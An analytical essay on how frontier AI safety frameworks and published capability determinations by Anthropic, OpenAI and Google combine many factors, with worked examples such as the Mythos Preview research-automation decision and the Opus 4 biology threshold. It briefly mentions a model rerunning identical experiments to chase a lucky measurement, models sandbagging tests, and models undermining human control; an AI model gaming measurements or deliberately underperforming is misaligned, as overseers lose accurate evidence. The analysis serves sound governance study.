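# Do many-factor AI risk assessments come down to a few decisive factors?

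## What it means for a many-factor assessment to turn on a few

A many-factor assessment is a way of reaching one decision from a list of separate factors. Judges, doctors and admissions committees make such assessments, and so do the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. These companies look at test scores, expert opinions and the experience of their own staff before declaring whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Even when the list of factors is long, some of them may not affect the decision.

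In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had crossed a threshold the company had set in advance for the automation of AI research. The concern was a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Much of the evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model looked worrying. The model beat the marks for top human performance on a suite of research tasks. On one task it made a language-model training program run about 52 times faster, when a fourfold speedup was considered equivalent to four to eight hours of skilled work. In a trial by outside testers, it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, while its predecessor had found two. An index built from hundreds of benchmarks showed the company's models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast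 as before, depending on when the analysts judged that progress had sped up.

Other evidence was more reassuring. Of 18 staff members surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the surrounding software. Staff had also collected examples of the model's poor research habits. After one optimisation job, for example, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The people behind the recent gains said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI.

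Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the line, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It published half a dozen kinds of evidence and said the "most significant factor" was that the model, which staff had used heavily in their daily work, did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. One official made this qualitative judgment after talking with employees and watching how research was going. The task suite played no part in the determination because recent models had passed almost everything in it.

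### The documents and the decision

The policy behind that decision is a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy for testing its most capable models and deciding which safeguards they need. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve developers had published one by December 2025. These policies are mostly voluntary, though California now requires large developers to publish one.

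Nine of METR's twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. The usual subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares other kinds of threshold. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may not. A threshold can also be set at a probability of harm, as in aviation regulation, but AI developers lack the long records of failures that aviation regulators use to calculate such probabilities.

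Capability thresholds are the compromise, but applying them requires judgment. Someone has to infer from several kinds of imperfect evidence whether a model would "significantly help" a science graduate to make a weapon, because this can't be measured directly. The Forum lists how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

The recorded answer is the developer's determination that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or that its risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. Outsiders learn the result from two kinds of document. A system card accompanies the release of a single model and describes its tests, abilities and safeguards. A risk report covers all of a company's models and argues for an overall level of risk. For example, the section of Anthropic's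 August 2026 *Risk Report* on models that might act against their developer's wishes goes through eight claims before giving an overall assessment.

### Four sources of collapse

If a hundred determinations were each scored on ten factors, the assessment would have collapsed if two of the factors were enough to predict nearly all the outcomes and the other eight added almost nothing to the prediction. Legal scholars have looked for such collapse in court opinions. In *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont*, Reichert contends that an American trademark test with thirteen factors has come down to two. Collapse is only a statistical pattern, and it can arise in at least four ways that call for quite different reactions.

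Sometimes the people who wrote the rule intended a few factors to decide the outcome. Under a non-compensatory rule, one factor can settle the outcome whatever the others show. Under a compensatory rule, strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another, so a student with a poor essay and a brilliant exam can still pass on the average. The trademark test can be non-compensatory. IP Update's *“X” marks the spot*, a law firm's note on an appeal court ruling of April 2026, reports that a single factor may be enough to decide the case. AI frameworks contain such rules too. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), either of two conditions is enough to meet the threshold for automated AI research: models that could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

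Caution can also make one factor decisive without any such clause. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. That one unresolved doubt was enough reason to add the safeguards, however well the models did on everything else.

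Factors are redundant when some can be predicted from others, whatever rule combines them. For example, a bank may consider an applicant's salary, tax bill and monthly savings, but these overlap so much that they provide perhaps one and a half factors' worth of information. Someone who knows the salary can guess the other two, and therefore the decision, even if the loan officer carefully considers all three.

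An assessment can turn on a few factors because the people making it take mental shortcuts. Faced with a long list, they may study one or two items closely, decide, and ignore the rest, even though the ignored factors might have carried independent information.

The legal scholar Barton Beebe gave the name "stampeding" to a slightly more troubling pattern. A judge reaches a conclusion from a few factors and then brings the rest into line with it, so the written opinion shows every factor supporting the same result. This can happen without dishonesty, because it is easy to read ambiguous evidence as support for a conclusion already reached.

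Counting outcomes is not enough to tell these apart. Collapse by design is the easiest to recognise, because a reader can predict it from the text of the rule before seeing any decisions. When the deciding factor is present, the outcome follows, and the other factors may favour any outcome without the decider explaining why they were set aside. A mental shortcut looks similar, in that the neglected factors disagree with the outcome or get a perfunctory line, but no rule allows the decider to neglect them.

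Redundancy and stampeding are harder to separate, since both produce a record in which all the factors agree. One check is to have people score each factor separately, without knowing the outcome or the other scores. The agreement will remain if the factors are truly redundant, but weaken or vanish if the decider stampeded. Dated drafts would also help, because under stampeding the scores on the minor factors would shift after the main conclusion had formed. For AI models, published documents rarely allow either check, because the developer usually picks the evidence, interprets it and announces the result in one text.

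An assessment that turns on a few factors is not always flawed. If a framework states openly that one condition suffices, a determination that rests on that condition follows the framework as intended, and a critic should argue about whether the condition is the right one. Redundancy need not make a decision worse either, though it misleads readers who count the items. Ten tests that share a weakness, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on all of them, offer little more protection than one. Shortcuts breach the procedure that the developer has described, but whether they lead to worse decisions is an empirical question, and the answer is less obvious than it seems. Stampeding is nearly always a fault because it spoils the record. Once someone has adjusted findings to fit a conclusion, those findings can no longer serve as evidence for it, and an outside reader cannot tell that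 the conclusion was ever in doubt.

### Nominal and effective weight

A collapse can also hide inside a rule that looks perfectly even-handed. Suppose that a developer scores each model on several factors, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. That weight is the factor's nominal weight, the importance that the framework assigns to it. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in outcomes that the factor accounts for. If the factors are uncorrelated, meaning that a high score on one tells you nothing about the scores on the others, the effective weight of factor *i* is

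$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}$$

where *w* is a factor's nominal weight and *σ* its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average from one model to the next.

Suppose five factors have a nominal weight of 20% each. Scores on the first have a standard deviation of 20 points, and scores on each of the other four have a standard deviation of 2. Because the nominal weights are equal, each factor's share of the variation in the total depends only on its squared standard deviation, which is 400 for the first factor and 4 for each of the others. The first therefore accounts for 400/416 of the variation, or about 96%, and each of the others accounts for just under 1%. Anyone who knew only the first score could predict the total almost perfectly, although that factor's nominal weight is only a fifth. To give all five the same influence, the developer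 would have to set the nominal weight of the first at roughly 2.4% and that of each of the others at 24.4%.

A many-factor assessment can come down to a few factors without anyone choosing that result, because the weights and the spread of the scores together make it inevitable.

The arithmetic matters for AI because tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Once every recent model passes a test, its results no longer vary, so its effective weight is zero wherever it stands in the framework. That is roughly what happened to the task suite in the Mythos Preview decision. The assessment then depends on the factors that still vary, which may be more subjective. Two months before that decision, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the equivalent threshold in the policy then in force, but conceded that ruling this out now took assessments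 "more subjective than we would like".

When factors rise and fall together, they jointly account for part of the variation in the total, and there is no single correct way to divide that part among them. Any one can stand in for the others. Five uncorrelated factors of equal weight and equal spread each account for 20% of the variation in the total. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.9, any one of the five predicts 92% of it. There is then no good answer to which factor "really" decided the result, as with the bank's loan form. Factors that tend to move in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total varies less than the formula would suggest.

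### The reversal test

Estimating effective weights requires many decisions scored on the same factors, and AI developers have not yet produced such a set. Each makes a handful of determinations a year, and the rules change in between. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect from February to July 2026. For single cases, a cruder test is more useful. A factor is decisive if the determination would have changed had the finding on that factor come out the other way and the others stayed the same.

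A factor's effective weight may not show whether it is decisive. A smoke alarm that has never gone off accounts for none of the variation in when people leave a building, but everyone would leave if it went off. Similarly, a safety factor on which every model has so far done well may have no effective weight and still be decisive.

In the Mythos Preview case, the test rules out several factors as decisive. Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion with more confidence if the model had failed the research tasks, or if the outside testers had seen two insights rediscovered instead of four. But if the Responsible Scaling Officer had found that the model could do the work of the entire research staff at competitive cost, the model would have crossed the threshold under the policy's terms.

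The interviews about the source of the recent gains are a less clear case. The measured speed-up was already around or above a doubling, so a finding that AI had caused it would have removed an important reason for saying no. But Anthropic gave three other reasons for discounting the speed-up, including that the credit would belong to earlier models and not to the one under assessment. An outsider can't tell whether the answer would have changed, and Anthropic says that the interviews, its most direct evidence on the point, are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

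An either-or rule also makes the test lopsided. A developer can say that a model has met the threshold if either condition holds, but must reject both to say that it has not, so both rejections are decisive. Anthropic gave exactly those two rejections as its reasons in the September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had now met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a system card dated a day earlier, the company had judged its newest model to be below the threshold and not close to replacing the research staff. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the company's answer had changed without any change in the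 finding that it had called most significant in April.

The test's result depends on how finely one divides the evidence, which is a weakness. The claim that "the model cannot replace our researchers" is decisive, but no single anecdote behind it is likely to be. The test also requires some idea of what the opposite finding would look like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The Mythos 5.1 card has the same gap. Biology experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with a median of 2, and none gave it a 4, which stands for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic does not say whether one such rating, or five, would have changed its determination.

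A claim that a few factors decide an assessment also has to specify which outcome they decide. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed that threshold, but still applied the same expanded biology restrictions it had chosen for the previous model. The opposite determination might have changed the card's wording more than the model's protections.

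## How the written frameworks combine their factors

A rule can combine several factors in three basic ways. It can make one finding sufficient (a single trigger), require every condition on a list to hold, or leave the decider to judge all the factors together. Developers use all three in their frameworks, sometimes within one paragraph, and the choice largely determines which factors can be decisive.

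The frameworks of three leading developers show how this works. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and the company plans to replace it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, called for a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds in *Path to Astra*, where it placed a model at the highest danger level for the first time.

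None of the three companies gives any factor a numerical weight. OpenAI comes closest to a ranking in a footnote that puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological weapons could do more harm. A reader therefore has to work out how much each factor matters from the logic of the rules.

### Findings that are enough alone

Most capability thresholds trigger a required response when a model reaches them. OpenAI tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat without ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical,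 the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Reassuring results elsewhere can't offset such a finding. A model that was useless at biology and at AI research would still trigger the halt if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It would also trigger the halt if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Many of the thresholds list alternatives like these, so a model can cross them in more than one way.

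All three companies apply two tests to automated AI research, one about replacing people and the other about the speed of progress.

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical level) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
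| Google | A model could do all the work of any team improving AI capabilities at Google, at about the same cost | Use of the model makes progress substantially faster than historical rates |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, meeting either test crosses a single threshold. Google treats the two as separate thresholds and recommends stronger security for the one about replacing researchers. The required speeds also differ. If AI tripled the pace of progress, that could be enough for Anthropic but would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google's wording is "substantially" faster, so someone would have to judge whether threefold qualified.

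### Lists on which every item must hold

Before OpenAI can set a threshold for a risk, it has to decide that the risk is worth tracking. OpenAI does this with five criteria, all of which a capability must meet:

- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
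- **Severe.** There is a believable scenario that ends in severe harm as the company defines it.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to put it right.

A capability that fails one of OpenAI's five criteria drops off the main list, even if it clearly meets the other four. When OpenAI introduced the criteria in 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list of "Research Categories" because, it said, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It dropped persuasion from the framework, citing its definition of severe harm, and left political manipulation to its usage rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness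 Framework* (2025) presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

Lists of this kind are hard to satisfy. If each of *n* independent conditions holds with probability *p*, the chance that they all hold is

$$p^n$$

while the chance that at least one of them holds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If five independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, all five will be met about a third of the time, and at least one will be met more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's five criteria are surely not independent, since a harm that kills thousands is also likely to be irremediable, so the true chance of meeting all five would be higher than this calculation suggests. Still, a company that requires every condition will act less often than one that requires any one of them, even if both use the same list and the same evidence.

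The measurability criterion differs from the others because it depends on whether a capability can be tested yet, not on how dangerous it is. A company could have good reason to fear a risk it can't yet test for, and the criterion would keep that risk off the main list. OpenAI partly makes up for this with the Research Categories. For example, it doesn't formally track a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction, but if a model reaches High in any tracked area, the company requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

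Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in either of two ways, one of which has a similar list of conditions. Automation must plausibly explain a doubling in the rate of progress, which the company may either observe or expect, and the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. The doubled rate must exceed both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

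"Doubling" the rate of progress is also more demanding than it sounds, because AI improvements multiply. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed this threshold repeatedly in 2026. Until February, its policy had a separate threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which version 3.4 no longer contains. The February rewrite described the acceleration test as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The difference is large, because researchers who get twice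 as much done will not necessarily advance the field twice as fast.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only offset declining progress from other sources and kept the overall pace level. AI would then be making progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI, but the company reasoned that the trend might continue without ever accelerating. Strong evidence of AI's contribution therefore can't satisfy the acceleration test unless the overall rate also rises. The company conceded that the idea behind the threshold, the onset of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

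In May it had also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred world-leading specialists.

### Google's path from capability to acceptance

Google describes the steps from testing to decision most explicitly. It first chooses which risks to examine. These are currently chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a group that covers AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' wishes). For each, it defines one or more Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of its framework added Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme but still significant risks.

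The company next assesses inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without protections. It runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, drawing on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. The plan may be to move the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

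If the model has reached a tracked or critical level, the company adds protections and assesses residual risk, which is the risk that remains. For misuse, the list of things it "could" take into account includes:

- how well the protections work
- how likely misuse is, and how bad it would be, including if someone got around the protections
- how widely the company plans to release the model
- what abilities and protections other public models have
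- how often related incidents have happened, and how severe they were

At a critical level, staff must add a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An unnamed "appropriate governance function" then decides.

For public release of a model that might be misused, the acceptance rule amounts to

$$\text{accept} = \lnot C \lor \big(D \land (S_1 \lor S_2 \lor S_3)\big)$$

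where ¬ means "not", ∨ "or" and ∧ "and". *C* means that the model has reached a tracked or critical level, and *D* that protections in the product have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. The three *S* terms concern the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would want to steal. Security can match the recommended level (*S₁*), the company can judge it adequate on other grounds (*S₂*), or the company can decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks (*S₃*).

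If the company finds that *C* is false, it accepts the risk, and none of the five considerations has any effect. The framework is deliberately designed so that the rest of the list matters only once a model has crossed the threshold.

Beyond that point, the rule requires both *D* and one of the *S* terms to hold. *S₂* lets the company replace its own recommended level with a judgement, so missing that level may not change the outcome.

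The two halves can also depend on the same fact. Suppose a competitor has already released a similar model with weak protections. Google counts that in favour of release under *D*, since one more such model adds little risk, and matching the competitor's security can satisfy *S₂*. The competitor's release could therefore largely meet both conditions. For AI research and misalignment, the considerations listed under *D* cover the model's own tendencies rather than other companies' models, but security can still be compared with competitors'.

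An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had much the same structure. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the existing thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, provided it had put a specified set of stronger protections in place and checked that the model needed nothing further. This second route was less flexible than Google's because it required a named standard of protection.

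### Weighing without weights

The findings that trigger these rules are matters of judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model covered by its framework and sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

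If the model stays below the warning scores, the group may end its inquiry there, concluding that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommending no further action. If the model exceeds them, the group can still ask for more research, such as laboratory studies or expert consultations, before deciding.

When the group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the model's capability level, the harms that could follow, the quality of the safeguards and the risk other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't say how to trade these off. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on the 2025 text, says the new structure is more sensible than the old one, but that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance,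 "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic relies even more on argument. For each threshold, it describes what a developer should be able to show, such as a "strong argument" that using or stealing the developer's models won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends these standards to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its own risk reports must set out the threats, the evidence about each model, the protections and any other relevant considerations, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

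Competitors' behaviour is the one consideration that two of the companies treat specially. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to another developer's riskier release only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. Google treats competitors' behaviour like any other item on its list.

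The main provisions sort as follows.

| | Single triggers | Conditions that must all hold | Open-ended weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Either test for automated research | The parts of the acceleration test | Whether there is a strong argument for safety; whether benefits justify risks |
| OpenAI | Reaching High or Critical in any tracked area | Five criteria for tracking a risk; limits on relaxing safeguards | Whether a model has crossed a threshold; whether safeguards suffice |
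| Google | Finding that a model is below every level | Adequate product protections and adequate security | Remaining risk after protections |

Only OpenAI comes close to promising to identify the decisive factors. For major releases, it promises to publish its test results, its reasoning and any other context about the model "that was decisive in the decision to deploy". It doesn't promise to show how a different finding would have changed the decision.

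### Computing power in the law

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Annex XIII, as adopted in 2024, lists seven criteria, without weights, that the European Commission considers when it designates such a model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computing power used in training, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users.

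Article 51 also uses one of the seven, training compute, as a threshold. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the law presumes that the model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the regulated class. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that, exceptionally, its model doesn't present systemic risks, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold by applying the annex.

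Computing power is therefore decisive by default, and the other evidence matters only if somebody raises it successfully. Compute is a weak measure of danger, but this is easier to tolerate because a company with a large but harmless model can present its case, and the Commission can still catch a small but dangerous one. The annex also contains a similar, smaller presumption that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

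California's law on frontier AI covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. A company that meets both conditions can't avoid this duty by showing that its model is harmless.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing a Code of Practice. For each systemic risk, signatories set measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. A good result on one risk doesn't make up for a bad result on another. The Code requires signatories to follow this decision rule but lets each company set its own thresholds.

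The law can also change which risks a company counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for the EU and California rules, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control and for harmful manipulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had excluded persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework. The company therefore uses two lists of risks, with different criteria for including a risk in each.

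### Grading the texts

The most detailed comparison of these documents so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible. The study gives supporting quotations and a reason for each score.

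The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from lacking practices that at least one competitor had already adopted. The gap between the median and this hypothetical company was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the company would have scored 75%.

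Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should state this limit as a probability and severity of harm, then connect it to paired thresholds, so that if a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another. Without a stated limit, a company defines acceptable risk implicitly through the protections it chooses, and outsiders have little to criticise. A stated limit also lets people see when the company later lowers its standards.

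These scores rate the written frameworks and cannot show how companies make decisions. A company might ignore an exact rule or apply a vague one carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The study also predates the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google frameworks, so its scores may no longer describe them. The study is good evidence that outsiders would struggle to predict decisions from the documents, but it does not show how many factors those decisions rest on.

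### The case for triggers and the case for judgement

A trigger is easier to check than a judgement. If a company has written that a certain finding requires a certain protection, employees and outsiders can see whether it put that protection in place. This has some legal importance because California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, and a company that wanted to avoid penalties would have some reason to write vaguely.

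Triggers can also give developers time to prepare. Google sets its alert thresholds to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before making a formal decision. A false alarm at this stage leads to some unneeded testing and engineering, which is a small problem compared with discovering a dangerous ability after release.

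A trigger can also stop reassuring evidence from cancelling out a serious doubt. One of Google's tracked levels applies when the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further protections. Under Google's wording, that doubt is enough to require a further assessment, though not necessarily to stop a release. If all the evidence were averaged instead, good behaviour in ordinary use might outweigh the doubt.

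The companies counter that they don't know enough to fix good triggers in advance. Anthropic began with tests specified beforehand but dropped them in October 2024 because, it said, they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve them ahead of time. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found shortfalls including a round of tests finished three days late, which it said had allowed better work, and an updated set of tasks that, on one reading, the policy didn't permit. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. In 2026 it also dropped fixed lists of protections for future capability levels, calling them "overly rigid".

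OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes a broadly similar approach. The company wants something close to a safety case before any major training run continues, but admits it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A good safety case would at least show the reasoning that a bare "holistic judgment" hides.

Honesty is another argument for relying on judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, concludes that it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That seems right, but it supports dropping a particular commitment a company won't keep more than it supports discretion in general. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification. Such weakening is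 harder to see the more a framework relies on judgement.

A trigger still leaves room for judgement, even when it is a number, because it constrains what follows from a finding but not how someone reaches that finding. Anthropic's acceleration test included a factor of two from the beginning, but the company still had to revise the wording twice in less than five months to settle what had to double.

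## What decided the published capability determinations

The written rules leave the key findings to judgement, so past decisions are a better guide to which factors matter. Eight determinations from May 2025 to November 2026 have enough of a public record to try the reversal test. Five are Anthropic's, two are OpenAI's and one is Google's. In some cases, one finding was clearly decisive. In others, the company had several findings that might each have been enough, or gave a reason that an outsider can't trace to any particular result.

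### The biology threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it had not used for any earlier model. They included automatic filters to block help with weapons and more than a hundred security controls to prevent theft of the model. The capability threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under the ordinary protections.

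Anthropic reported both models' tests in one system card, so readers can see which results differed between the model that got the stronger protections and the one that didn't.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of help with a weapons plan | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Biodefence experts questioning the model | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some steps | Some improvement, too little to matter |
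| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the ability out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | Close on three |

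The last four tests did little to separate the two models. The questions with images were already uninformative before either model came out, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it under ordinary protections. The second virology task put both models in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule was to evaluate further. That leaves the trial, the experts' reports and the first virology task.

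In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average score of 25% and the group with Opus 4 an average of 63%. The ratio between these scores, 2.53, was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, so the model would have passed if 2.8 were treated as a pass mark. Anthropic instead called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

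The caution was reasonable, because the trial was far too small to support a fine distinction. Anthropic gave a margin of ±13 percentage points on both averages. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9 and the model would not have met the criterion. On the other hand, every participant's plan contained critical failures, and the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released model.

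It's hard to say whether a lower trial result would have changed the decision, partly because Anthropic explained the decision in several ways. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic cited "clearly superior performance" over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its key tests. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's Jared Kaplan said of the trials that Opus 4 did significantly better than Google search and earlier models. The system card also mentions better use of biological tools, alongside poor performance on other important steps. Reversing one of the three distinguishing results might not have changed the outcome, but reversing all three almost certainly would have, since Sonnet 4 had results like that and was released with ordinary protections.

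Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections for any model that it couldn't show to be far enough below the threshold. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. It therefore applied them because it couldn't rule the ability out, and several results contributed to that uncertainty. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked how exactly the company had got from its tests to its conclusion. The system card narrows down the possible answers but doesn't provide a definite one.

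Besides test results, the announcement says that Anthropic had expected since its previous model to need ASL-3 protections soon, and that adopting them early gave it time to refine them. A company whose safeguards are ready can act on a doubt more easily than one that would have to delay a release. The published documents don't show how much this affected the decision.

For the next level up, substantial help to state weapons programmes, Anthropic relied more on comparison with the previous model. An outside expert spent two days with Opus 4 and found that it could help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was far below the threshold. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic treated this as only weak evidence, because a series of small improvements can cross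 a threshold without any of them looking large. It also had other evidence, including six computational biology tasks. Opus 4 scored clearly below the cutoff for ruling the ability out on four of them.

### Precaution at OpenAI and an alert at Google

OpenAI's first High designation for biology followed similar reasoning. In July 2025 the company applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It conceded in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. It reported a range of biology tests but didn't identify any one of them as the source of its doubt. A confident finding that the model fell short of the High threshold would have changed the designation, but the record doesn't show which test could have supported that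 finding.

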